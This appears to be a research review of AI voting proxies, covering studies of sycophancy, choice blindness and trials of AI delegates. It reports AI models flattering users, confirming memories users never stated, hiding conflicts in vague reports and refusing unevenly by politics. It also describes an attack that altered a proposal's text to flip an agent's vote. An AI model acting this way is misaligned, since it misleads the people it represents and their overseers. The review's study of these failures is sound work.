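Invented profiles may be tidier than the traces real people leave. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected such traces from 38 students at US colleges, who used a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks as they would any other chatbot. Each student sent 90 messages on average, mostly about everyday topics such as coursework, writing, food and money.

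The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, such as whether it was wrong to ask a friend to wear a hairnet while cooking. They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5 per cent of a sample.

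Each model answered without context and with each of three kinds of context: unrelated synthetic conversation, a student's real chat history, and a memory profile of up to 20 sentences that a model had distilled from that history. The first column of the table gives the share of sycophantic replies without context, and the other columns give the change from that baseline in percentage points. Changes in brackets are not statistically significant.

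| Model | No context | Unrelated conversation | Real chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−1) | (+2) | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | (−6) |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9 | (+5) | (+3) |

With a memory profile, roughly three quarters of Gemini's replies found no fault with the user, up from 30 per cent. These figures come from a regression that allows the effect to differ by gender and politics, so the 45-point increase strictly applies only to participants who were neither men nor liberals. The estimated increase for the other groups is between 37 and 48 points, and the differences are not statistically significant.

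The profile may not be the only cause. The prompt that supplied it also included an instruction to respond based on the user's personality, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the profile's contents. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference, and even unrelated conversation made three of the models more agreeable. A voting proxy would normally receive both a profile and an instruction to use it. But it would predict a vote rather than judge the user's conduct, so these percentages don't estimate how many votes would be wrong.

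In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy the US government could adopt for each of ten topics, including immigration, taxes and abortion, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. They also rated how accurately each model had guessed their politics from the history.

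Chat history alone did not significantly change how closely explanations matched the student's views. When the model had guessed those views correctly, its explanations matched them more closely than when it made no guess, by about a quarter of a point for GPT 4.1 Mini and 0.4 points for Claude. Students rated explanations written with and without their history differently 48 per cent of the time, but some of that may be ordinary variation between runs, since they never compared two explanations written without their history.

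Jain and colleagues call this perspective sycophancy, but whether it is a fault in a proxy depends on the task. When the proxy infers Marta's vote, its answer should match her views more closely as its model of her improves. But if it also fits its answer to her views when explaining the road charge so that she can decide, it slants the explanation towards what she already thinks.

### Stated opinions and identity labels

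A voter's record often holds both what she has said about an issue and labels such as her party. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the two with 450 invented news items about US policy, each with evidence for both the left and the right. Thirteen models wrote a comment on each item for a user. The prompt included a description of the user's political group, a first-person opinion, both or neither. The groups were nine types of American voter defined by the Pew Research Center. Three models, two of them among the 13 tested, scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

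The label alone moved all 13 models towards the group's typical position, although the user had expressed no view. Fu and colleagues explain that the model must first guess what a member of the group would think, which is stereotyping, and then shift its own answer towards that guess, which is sycophancy. The first step can happen in a twin with no user present. Together, the two steps can produce an answer tailored to a view the user doesn't hold. A model told only that Ray is conservative might guess that he opposes a higher minimum wage and argue against it, when he supports it.

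Models that followed labels more tended to follow opinions less. Fu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's average score after right-leaning cues and after left-leaning ones. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points with labels and −5.2 with opinions, meaning that it moved away from the user's stated opinion. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap was 4.6 with labels and 10.3 with opinions. Across all 13 models, the two rankings correlated at −0.76, though the exact order is uncertain with so few models.

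A benchmark that tests only stated opinions would rate Llama as the more sycophantic of the two. But Llama might well be the better delegate, because a delegate should follow what its owner says about a measure and give little weight to her label once she has stated her view. General sycophancy scores therefore can't simply be used to rank voting proxies.

For a voter like Ray, the most informative cases are those where the label and the opinion conflict. When a user labelled as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, the answers from Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b still moved to the right, by 6.9 and 6.8 points. A proxy that did the same could give Ray's party more weight than his own statement about wages. The three judging models agreed with one another less when both cues were present, so the sizes of these shifts are approximate.

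A label's influence is also harder to notice than that of a stated opinion. The judges found that 18 per cent of comments written without a cue presented one position as the only defensible one. The share rose to 38 per cent after a stated opinion but only to 30 per cent after a label, even though the label had clearly moved the comments' political stance. A comment shifted by a label can look balanced to a user who has no neutral version to compare it with.

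In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues gave five of the models a political persona of their own, making them more like a digital twin. The persona changed a model's starting position but explained at most 1.3 per cent of the variation in how far the user's cues then moved it. Telling a model whose views to represent may therefore do little to protect it from the user's cues. However, these personas described groups, and a detailed record of an individual might make a model harder to sway.

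All the material concerns US politics, and GPT-4.1 wrote the news items and opinions. In a check on 100 responses, the judging models' scores correlated with people's scores at 0.63, which is high enough to trust the broad pattern but not small differences between models.

### Wording, premises and political biographies

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested a wider set of cues and much newer models in *Framing the Narrative*. They define ideological mimicry as a shift in a model's political stance towards the position signalled in the conversation. Models are sensitive to many small changes in a prompt, so the direction of the shift distinguishes mimicry from random instability. The researchers asked ten models about ten contested topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and placed every answer on a five-point scale.

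One treatment changed only the politically loaded terms, for instance asking about "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". This moved answers by an average of 0.74 points towards the side that uses the term. The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven models with public weights, and in 4.2 per cent for the three closed models. Reversals were more common in multiple-choice answers, the format a ballot uses, than in free text.

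A second treatment built an assumption into the question, for example that immigrants strain public services or that they contribute to economic growth. Answers to opposing versions differed by an average of 1.14 points. This is weaker evidence of mimicry, because someone can believe both claims without contradiction, and a model that agrees with each has not necessarily changed its position on immigration policy.

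The third treatment kept the question the same and added a biography of the user that gave their ideology, race, gender, age and education. Ideology had by far the largest effect. Answers for liberal and conservative users differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points in the open models that completed this part. The other characteristics had small and inconsistent effects, so models seem to respond much more to a stated ideology than to demographic hints about it.

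Ideology is legitimate evidence for a proxy that knows little else about a voter, so its answers should differ somewhat between the two groups of users. The results on terminology are more troubling because the choice of term contains no information about the voter. If Marta's rating of the charge is close to the cut-off, a shift of 0.74 points could decide her vote, and that shift would come from a word chosen by the official who writes the question.

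### Where sycophancy could enter a proxy

Sycophancy can first enter when software asks Marta about her views. A sycophantic interviewer could warmly endorse her first complaint about the cost of driving and ask for more like it, so that the record contains many complaints but doesn't mention buses. Fu and colleagues cite earlier research in which conversations with AI changed people's attitudes and made them more confident in biased views. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a sycophantic interviewer distorts the preferences it collects.

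*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests more closely what happens once a remark is in the record. It is a benchmark for personal assistants that keep notes about their users. It stores a user's claim in the assistant's memory, asks follow-up questions that don't request the claim, and scores whether the assistant repeats it and whether it starts to present the claim as a fact or as its own view. Marta's angry remark that the charge would ruin her bakery could return months later as an established reason to vote no.

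The most relevant evidence is about the stage of inferring the vote, but even that evidence is indirect. In the experiments on labels, wording and biographies, the models mostly gave opinions as assistants. None of those experiments tested whether a real voter's twin would vote differently if it had the same record but different cues. Instructing a model to predict Marta's answer might reduce its tendency to please her, or it might make the model give more weight to every hint about her. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares delegate voting with asking the proxy to act as a trustee. Acting as a trustee would change the proxy's aim, but the cues would remain.

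Sycophancy could also affect what the proxy tells Marta afterwards. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, gave seven models Reddit posts about personal conflicts, first as a stranger's account to evaluate and then as the user's own message. Between 27.7 per cent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46.3 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the critical judgements the models made in response to the first version disappeared in the second. The reverse change was rare. Part of the difference may arise because only the first prompt asked for an evaluation, so a model that gave none in the second was not necessarily being sycophantic.

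Their test of mood avoids this problem because it kept the user's message the same and changed only the information about her recent feelings. This information raised sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by 17 to 25 percentage points on the same posts. Negative moods, especially loneliness and distress, had the largest effects. The models often became non-committal instead of openly taking the user's side.

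A non-committal report from a proxy could be as harmful as a flattering one. Suppose the proxy votes yes for Marta, then finds a remark in her record that points to no. If she mentions that she has had a miserable week, the proxy might not tell her about the conflict, and she would have no reason to correct the vote. Users who already trust the proxy too much would be even less likely to ask about conflicts.

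Marta could also prompt a false report herself. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, tests whether a model confirms plausible memories that are not in its store. If Marta says "as I told you, I have always opposed these charges" and the proxy agrees, although she never said so, its answer is a preference hallucination caused by sycophancy. If the software then saves the exchange, the record will appear to support the false claim.

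### Whether newer models do better

Some newer models follow these cues much less than older ones. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, real chat histories, memory profiles or both made every model except GPT 5.1 significantly more sycophantic. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that changing politically loaded terms reversed at most 0.9 per cent of multiple-choice answers from Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the most recent models they tested.

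Developers may also have less commercial reason than critics fear to make models flatter people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who didn't know which model they were using showed no demand for a version more sycophantic than the standard one. They preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o and chose to use it again 5.6 percentage points more often. The experiment does not show that people want less sycophancy than they already get.

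Progress has been uneven. GPT-6 Luna, which is about as new as Haiku 5.5, switched sides in 20.9 per cent of multiple-choice pairs when the terms changed. GPT 5.1 was stable under personalisation, but this does not mean it was free of sycophancy, since it found no fault with the user in 41 per cent of replies even without context. Haiku 5.5 still gave liberal and conservative users answers that differed by 0.61 points.

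Some models also avoid taking a side by not answering. Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9 per cent of the questions that came with a user biography. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59 per cent of them, even after repeated attempts, and failed more often when the user was conservative. If a voting proxy failed in the same way, conservatives would lose their vote, or have to answer more questions themselves, more often than liberals. None of these experiments tested Opus 5.5, the model behind the most accurate twins built from interviews.

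## How people instruct a twin and judge whether it represents them

A careful owner could catch many of a proxy's errors. Marta, for example, knows she never mentioned delivery costs, and she could overrule a "no" vote she would not have cast. That is a good reason to let owners write their proxy's instructions, correct its record and approve its answers. But an owner's approval is evidence that the proxy is faithful only if she is more likely to approve a faithful proxy than an unfaithful one. In several experiments, people readily endorsed answers that were not theirs.

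### Written instructions or past choices

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether people convey their preferences to an agent better in words or through their choices. They asked US adults to choose between two lotteries at a time, each offering sums of money with given probabilities, and analysed the results of 267 participants. After 13 choices, participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar lotteries on their behalf. They could see their earlier choices as they wrote, and the agent's decisions could determine their bonus, so they had a financial reason to write carefully. Participants then made their own choices in 13 new pairs.

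For each participant, the researchers built two agents on Claude Opus 4.5 and gave one the earlier choices and the other the instructions. The table shows how often these agents and three alternatives predicted the new choices.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the participant's 13 choices | 73% |
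| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The model predicted participants' choices better from their past choices than from their instructions, by a small but statistically significant margin. Two past choices between difficult pairs were enough to match the instructions. Neither past choices nor instructions made the predictions much more accurate than they were with no information about the participant. Participants never faced exactly the same pair twice, so nobody can tell how many of the remaining errors came from their own inconsistency.

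Most of the gap seems to arise because people find it hard to put their preferences into words. The agents did about as well with instructions that Claude wrote as with the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the participants' and referred much more often to expected value, a lottery's average payout. But when Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than the participants' own.

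The hardest people to predict were those who showed a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, they should still prefer the $30 option when both probabilities are divided by four, to 25 and 20 per cent. Many people instead switch to the $40 option. Participants could show up to four reversals of this general kind, and accuracy fell with each one, by 4.1 points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more dimensions, which makes them harder to explain in writing.

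Participants also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the more accurate one, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. This is limited evidence against owners' judgement, because participants hadn't seen either agent's answers, and using past choices instead of instructions improved accuracy by an average of less than half a question in 13.

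When agents had both instructions and past choices, and the two pointed to different answers, Claude followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. A voter's choice of model may therefore affect, without her knowing it, how much weight her instructions carry.

Lottery choices reveal little about political values. A lottery has only a few features, all shown on the screen, and affects only the chooser, whereas a vote affects other people and can express loyalty or principle. Marta's remark about buses is probably a better guide to her view of the road charge than several past votes on other measures would be. Past choices may therefore have no advantage in politics, where few voters have a record of a dozen votes on nearly identical questions. The other finding, that people leave out of their instructions things that matter to their decisions, seems more likely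 to apply to voting.

### Twelve people who helped build their agents

In Fell's *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), 12 UK residents each had an AI agent that represented their views on household energy, and they could read its answers and correct it. They were chosen for variety in age, home technology and experience with AI. Each person first completed a survey about their values, personality and home, which GPT-5 turned into a second-person description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description, responded to three scenarios and then read the agent's responses. If the agent's responses differed substantially from their own, a model used their comments to revise the description and the agent responded again.

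Participants later answered a survey with five new scenarios, and their agents responded to the same scenarios separately. In the survey, ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. Some agents took the same side as their owner in every new scenario, but at least one almost never did. Participants had not seen these answers when they rated their agents, only the interview tests, which usually ended with an answer they liked.

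The agents did best where participants agreed with one another, which is where a personal description matters least. The agents always chose a side, even though participants sometimes chose neither. One scenario involved a proposal to slow the charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the owner against. An owner looking only at their own agent could not have spotted this pattern.

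In another disagreement, one participant opposed a proposal because a sick child might go cold without a fail-safe. The agent supported the proposal but asked for "strong transparency and safeguards". An owner who skimmed that explanation might well approve it without noticing that the agent had voted the other way.

Fell argues that helping to build an agent can act as an "overtrust engine", raising people's trust in it while hiding its errors. The study's results are consistent with this but can't establish it, because there was no comparison group of people who received an agent without helping to build it. Twelve people are also too few to estimate how common misplaced trust is, and Fell does not treat the counts as estimates.

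### Why a vague or flattering profile is easy to accept

One likely reason for the high ratings is the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept general statements as accurate descriptions of oneself, as people do with horoscopes. A statement like "You value fairness and want to keep control of your choices" would fit most supporters and most opponents of the road charge. The interview may have strengthened the effect, because participants could see their own details going into the description.

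The descriptions were also flattering. One described a participant as identifying strongly with helping others and with being humble and modest. Some participants toned such claims down, and one said that whether he really was environmentally responsible was "another matter". But disputing a compliment takes some honesty, and not everyone will do it. Fell also mentions the IKEA effect, people's tendency to overvalue things they helped make.

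Some participants may have approved of an agent that represented who they would like to be rather than who they are. One wanted the energy discount for poorer households to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from sitting watching television. The agent replied that these households might struggle to change when they use energy. The participant then said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", although it had just contradicted them.

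A developer could measure how much of this approval is specific to the owner by showing her two profiles, her own and a stranger's of similar age and background. If she approves both about equally often, her approval is weak evidence that the proxy represents her in particular.

### When the interview changes the preference

Household energy is unfamiliar to most people, and some participants seem to have formed their opinions during the interview. One began by opposing automated control of appliances, but after reading the agent's response concluded that their real objection was to control by outside companies. So if a researcher compares an agent with its owner only at the end and finds that they agree, the researcher can't tell whether the agent's position changed, the owner's did, or both.

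Disagreement is hard to interpret too. Another participant opposed special energy tariffs for people who struggle with their bills, but the agent did not adopt this view until the description stated it outright. In the later survey, the agent opposed a proposal involving such a tariff, but the participant was now neutral. The agent may have applied one remark too broadly, or the participant may have changed their mind. Fell accepts that the later survey isn't a stable standard for what people really wanted. The agents' shared leanings are better evidence of a fault, because random changes of mind would not all go in one direction.

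A better design would record each person's answer before they see the agent's, then ask again afterwards. A second group would answer the same questions twice without an agent. If the first group's answers moved towards their agents' answers more than the second group's answers changed, some of the final agreement would be due to the agents' influence. This design would not detect whether a sycophantic interviewer had already swayed the first answers.

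### Defending answers one never gave

Owners who review a proxy's answers have to notice any they would not have given themselves. Researchers test a similar ability in choice blindness experiments, in which they secretly replace a person's answer and ask the person to explain the false one. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people objected to only 13 per cent of the swaps. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) found that 69 per cent of people missed at least one of two reversals of their moral opinions.

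Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the method on the street during Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants rated 12 policies that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, such as higher petrol taxes. Meanwhile, the experimenter filled in a second answer sheet that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. Participants explained several of the altered answers, and 92 per cent then accepted a total score that placed them in the opposing camp. One in ten switched their voting intention to the other coalition. The researchers' headline figure, that 48 per cent were open to a switch, is a looser measure because it includes the 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after.

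In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether the change lasts. They recruited participants on a Swedish university campus and had them answer on a tablet that moved some answers across the midpoint of the scale. A week later, participants' attitudes on those issues were still shifted toward the false answers, compared with their attitudes on issues the tablet had left alone. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 232 people. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who also argued for it shifted more. A proxy that invites its owner to explain why she agrees with a wrong vote might therefore lead her to adopt the view behind it.

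Experiments in other countries confirmed that people let altered answers pass, but did not confirm that this changes their vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran their experiment in Argentina, in person and online, before the 2015 presidential election. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, altered Americans' ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump by moving them towards the middle rather than reversing them. The participant counts below exclude control groups, and the points are on 100-point scales.

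| Experiment | People | Altered answers corrected | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, Sweden | 113 | 22% of those discussed | Voting intention moved 16 points, compared with 2 in the control group |
| Strandberg and colleagues, Sweden | 140 | 48% | Attitudes moved 13 points, and about 5 after a week |
| Rieznik and colleagues, in person | 56 | 40% | Nobody switched candidates |
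| Rieznik and colleagues, online | 2,472 | 45% | 5% changed their voting intention, not significantly more than the 3.9% in the control group |
| Strandberg and colleagues, United States, in person | 69 | 12% of those discussed | No change in ratings of the candidates' competence |

People in Argentina who kept their candidate often cited strong feelings about the other party, or said that the questions missed what they really believed. People may therefore keep a firm allegiance while their opinions on single issues remain easy to change, and most ballot measures concern a single issue. In the 2018 Swedish experiment, people were most likely to correct an answer when it was both extreme and confidently held. Owners would therefore probably miss a proxy's errors most often on measures they have no firm opinion about.

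*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) challenges the idea that people fail to notice the swaps. In two experiments with 64 people and pairs of images, participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not they reported it, and they did not report many of the swaps they noticed. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Some of the apparent blindness may therefore be politeness or trust.

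Whether owners miss an error or notice it and say nothing matters less for a proxy than for psychology, because the error becomes a vote either way. Wu (2026) makes a similar point in *Aligning to Illusions* about the human judgements that developers use to train models. In Wu's experiment, 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and failed to report 91 per cent of the swaps. People may feel freer to contradict software than a researcher standing in front of them, but participants in the Argentine online experiment also left more than half of the altered answers uncorrected.

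Suppose a proxy prepares 100 votes, 20 of them wrong, and Marta reviews them and approves every correct one. If she catches between 12 and 48 per cent of the errors, the range in the table, about 82 to 88 per cent of the votes she approves will be correct, compared with 80 per cent before her review. She would probably catch more errors than the participants did, because she knows that proxies make mistakes, while the participants had no reason to expect a trick.

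### The owner's authority

A defender of proxies could reply that Marta has authority over how a proxy represents her, whatever researchers find. People appoint lawyers and elect representatives without requiring them to pass an accuracy test, even though these agents sometimes act differently than the people they represent would. If Marta reads her proxy's answer and likes it better than her own, it becomes her view, just as it would if a friend had persuaded her. She may also prefer a proxy that votes as the more considerate person she hopes to be.

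This is a good argument about who should decide whether a proxy may act for Marta, but it doesn't show whether the proxy predicts her votes. Only a comparison with answers she gave independently can show that. If Marta knows that a proxy matches 70 per cent of her votes and authorises it anyway, she has made no mistake. But her approval doesn't make the proxy more accurate, and if she approved it because she believed it matched 90 per cent, her consent was based on a false belief.

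Choice blindness makes the argument from authority harder to apply. *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019) discusses how to interpret people who give reasons for a choice they did not make. Such a person may be wrong about what she chose, in which case her endorsement gives the false answer no authority. Or a trick may have changed her preference, so that she now holds the view she is defending. A proxy's owner could be in either position, and her approval would look the same in both.

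Her authority also covers only what she has approved. If Marta reads the road charge measure and approves a "yes", she has come close to casting the vote herself. If she approves a profile that says she cares about clean air and fairness, the model still has to infer her vote on the charge, and she has not approved that inference. Even when she approves each vote, it would be safer for her to mark her own answer before seeing the proxy's, so that she can compare the two.

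## Trials and early uses of AI agents that vote

In a few trials, people made their own choices before anyone consulted an agent, so researchers could compare the agent's choices with theirs. The agents matched people's choices more often than chance in every trial, though sometimes only slightly. In other studies, researchers have asked participants how well an agent represented them, or have used invented voters instead of real ones. Outside the laboratory, a large asset manager has adopted AI to help it vote its clients' shares, and a growing number of people ask chatbots which party to support.

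### Predicting policy choices in Brazil

In the Brazilian experiment by Gudiño and colleagues, fine-tuned models predicted which of two policies a stranger would choose, using only a demographic description. Meta's LLaMA-2 was right 76.7 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B scored about 70 per cent, and BERT, a much older and smaller language model, did no better than chance.

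The models were more accurate than a rule that simply follows party orientation in 21 of 24 comparisons. Each comparison set one model against the rule, with the choices split by the participant's politics and by the programme a proposal came from. For left-wing participants and proposals from Lula's programme, the rule was right 71 per cent of the time and every model at least 80 per cent. The rule makes no prediction when both proposals come from the same programme, but the models were still right between 65 and 77 per cent of the time in those cases.

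The party rule is a fairly weak baseline, though. The models had trained on other participants' choices among the same 67 proposals, so they could learn which proposals were popular overall. A simple tally of those choices would use the same information, and it might have done nearly as well as the models here too, given how well the item mean did against the Columbia twins.

Some predictions also depended on which proposal came first. Before fine-tuning, the models always picked the first option. Training on both orders reduced this bias but didn't remove it, and in some cases a model made the same choice in both orders less than 70 per cent of the time. When the choice changes with the order, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so its accuracy on those pairs is no better than chance. A proxy could detect these cases by running both orders, and then ask its owner.

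All six language models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, even after Gudiño and colleagues balanced the group sizes. The researchers concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of augmented democracy, though the models they tested are now several generations old.

### Choosing city projects in Zurich

Participatory budgeting lets residents decide how to spend part of a public budget. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) used ballots from an online experiment in which 180 university students chose among 24 Zurich projects, with 60,000 Swiss francs to spend. They then had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 fill in 180 ballots each. In one version, the model was told only that it was voting as a university student in Zurich. In the other, each agent had a persona based on one student's questionnaire. The persona included the student's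 district, their interest in nature, culture and transport, and how much weight they put on district, topic and cost.

For ballots with five choices, the researchers measured how far each agent's ballot overlapped with the student's:

overlap = projects that both chose ÷ projects that either chose

If two of the five choices match, the overlap is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The first row of the table is calculated for ballots filled in at random.

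| Who filled in the ballot | Average overlap with the student |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-2, no persona | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no persona | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-2 with persona | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with persona | 0.30 |

GPT-4 with a persona therefore matched about two of its student's five choices, compared with about one for a random ballot. This is low given that the personas covered district, topic and cost, and each of the 24 projects was a different combination of those three features. Part of the shortfall may come from the students' own inconsistency, which the overlap figures don't correct for.

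GPT-4 also followed the personas too literally. Students typically gave nearly half of their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, and the agents gave more. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students were also thinking of the wider community. A proxy that turned every stated interest into a voting rule would cast more self-interested votes than its owner would.

The agents voted more alike than the students did. When voters could approve any number of projects, students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24, with a median of 10. GPT-4's ballots varied much less, with a median of 5. Raising the temperature made the agents' ballots more varied but didn't bring the overall result closer to the students'. Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially for cycling, possibly because of a stereotype about what students want.

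Reversing the list of projects or their numbers changed the agents' overall ranking, but each agent still gave a convincing rationale. Someone reading a single ballot and its explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the order mattered.

### Shareholder votes in a Stanford class

Shareholders can vote on proposals at a company's annual meeting, such as whether it should report on its emissions. Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 trial that used such votes. Free Systems is the lab of Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford. The participants were 30 undergraduates in his class, who voted yes or no on ten real proposals before the class met. They did not know that their answers would later serve as a test.

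Each student then talked to an agent about how they wanted it to vote. The software saved their answers and placed them in the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On average, the agents matched 62 per cent of the students' earlier votes, and two agents matched all ten.

Both students who trained those agents had pushed for hard questions. One noticed that her agent kept asking about topics she had already covered, so she told it to ask ten controversial questions that she would find difficult. The other answered only a few questions about specific votes, then had his agent interview him about his values and challenge his replies. Hall and his co-authors think this is probably a good way to train such agents, but say they need to repeat the tests.

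Ten votes per student are too few to measure any one agent's accuracy well. An agent with a true accuracy of 70 per cent would get all ten right about once in 35 attempts, so a perfect score does not prove near-perfect accuracy. The average across students is also uncertain. If all 300 votes were independent, a result of 62 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from about 56 to 68 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger, because the same model voted on the same ten proposals for every student.

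The two perfect scores are still unlikely to be pure luck. If 30 agents had voted by coin toss, the chance of at least two perfect scores would be about 1 in 2,450. (The post gives 1 in 4,600, which would fit about 22 agents.) Under the more demanding assumption that every agent had the average accuracy of 62 per cent, the chance is about 3 per cent. So some agents probably represented their owners better than others. The interviews may be the reason, or those two students' views may have been easier to predict.

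The class compared the agents with coin tosses rather than with a rule that always votes with the majority. The post doesn't report how the students split, so readers can't tell whether the agents would have beaten that rule. It also reports no retest, although Hall and his co-authors admit that the students did not know what they thought on many issues.

### When the agents bargained

The following week, the class put the agents into a simulated legislature to vote on the three proposals that had divided the students most. Each agent had 100 tokens for buying and selling votes. The software enforced every deal, and students could watch but not intervene.

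One agent voted against its owner on all three proposals and gave no clear reason. The post calls this a total breakdown, but chance could explain it. If each agent matched its owner's vote 62 per cent of the time, it would get all three wrong with probability 0.38³, or about 5 per cent, so one or two such agents would be expected in a class of 30.

Other failures had more to do with the bargaining. One agent switched sides on the proposal its owner cared about most, and she wondered whether she had told it too little about how strongly she felt. Many agents bought votes that were already going their way. One agent did bargain as its owner would have wanted, selling its vote on the issue he cared about least and spending the tokens on the other two, though according to the post this may have been a fluke.

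A list of yes and no answers doesn't show which votes a person would trade for others. This matters less in an ordinary referendum, where nobody can buy votes, than in a council or legislature. The tokens were also worthless outside the game, so the trial doesn't show how agents would bargain over anything of value.

### Changing a vote by changing the proposal

Hall also tested an agent of his own, as he describes in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. He wrote a statement of his views on corporate governance with Claude Opus 4.5, and asked the agent about a proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given. He then manipulated the text of the proposal, and the agent recommended voting yes.

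One successful attack proves that the weakness exists, though not how common it is. That makes it more informative than one correct answer, which doesn't show how often the agent is right. Hall notes that advanced models often recognise and object to this kind of manipulation. In the changed-cue test described earlier, the cues came from the user or an official's choice of words. In this attack, the cue comes from someone with a direct interest in the result, who can try different versions until one works.

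A second agent followed the published principles of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote. With the right instructions, it agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real proposals. Small changes in the wording of the instructions shifted this figure noticeably. Hall also adjusted the instructions while checking the results, so agreement on new proposals might be lower. The agent was harder to sway than one without the ISS principles, but Hall still reversed its answer on one proposal by adding claims about who supported it.

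ISS applies written policies to many similar proposals, which should make its votes easier to copy than those of a student who has never written a policy. The difference between 90 and 62 per cent is only weak evidence of this, because the models and the proposals also differed. Hall, who discloses consulting income from Meta and the crypto investor a16z, concludes that such agents can advise voters but should not vote unsupervised.

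### Agents that speak for people in a discussion

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) studied agents that both argue and choose for people. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. In a preregistered experiment, 746 US adults divided a budget among four priorities on topics in AI safety. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

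Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one, they discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took their place in the discussion. A neutral agent drafted the budget in both discussions. In the third process, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 with the single AI system. On these ratings, agents recovered just over half of the gap between the single system and direct participation. The paper's summary gives a more favourable figure of 68 per cent, which comes from a separate questionnaire. Even when participants spoke for themselves, the discussion included no other humans. When the researchers asked participants to compare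 being represented by an agent with talking to real people, opinion split evenly.

Anthis and colleagues measured the agents' fidelity by asking participants for their opinion. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their views accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. Fell's participants were just as approving, including some whose agents later disagreed with them. Anthis and colleagues had also asked each person for their preferred budget beforehand. Having the agent fill in the same budget and comparing the two would have been a much better test of whether it could predict its owner's preferences.

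Participants' preferred budgets also shifted, by an average of 13.9 percentage points when an agent spoke for them and 15.4 points when they took part themselves, a small but statistically significant difference. An agent that relies on an interview from before the discussion may therefore argue for a position that its owner is about to give up. Some of the shift may be ordinary inconsistency, which can't be separated out because no group filled in the budget twice with nothing in between.

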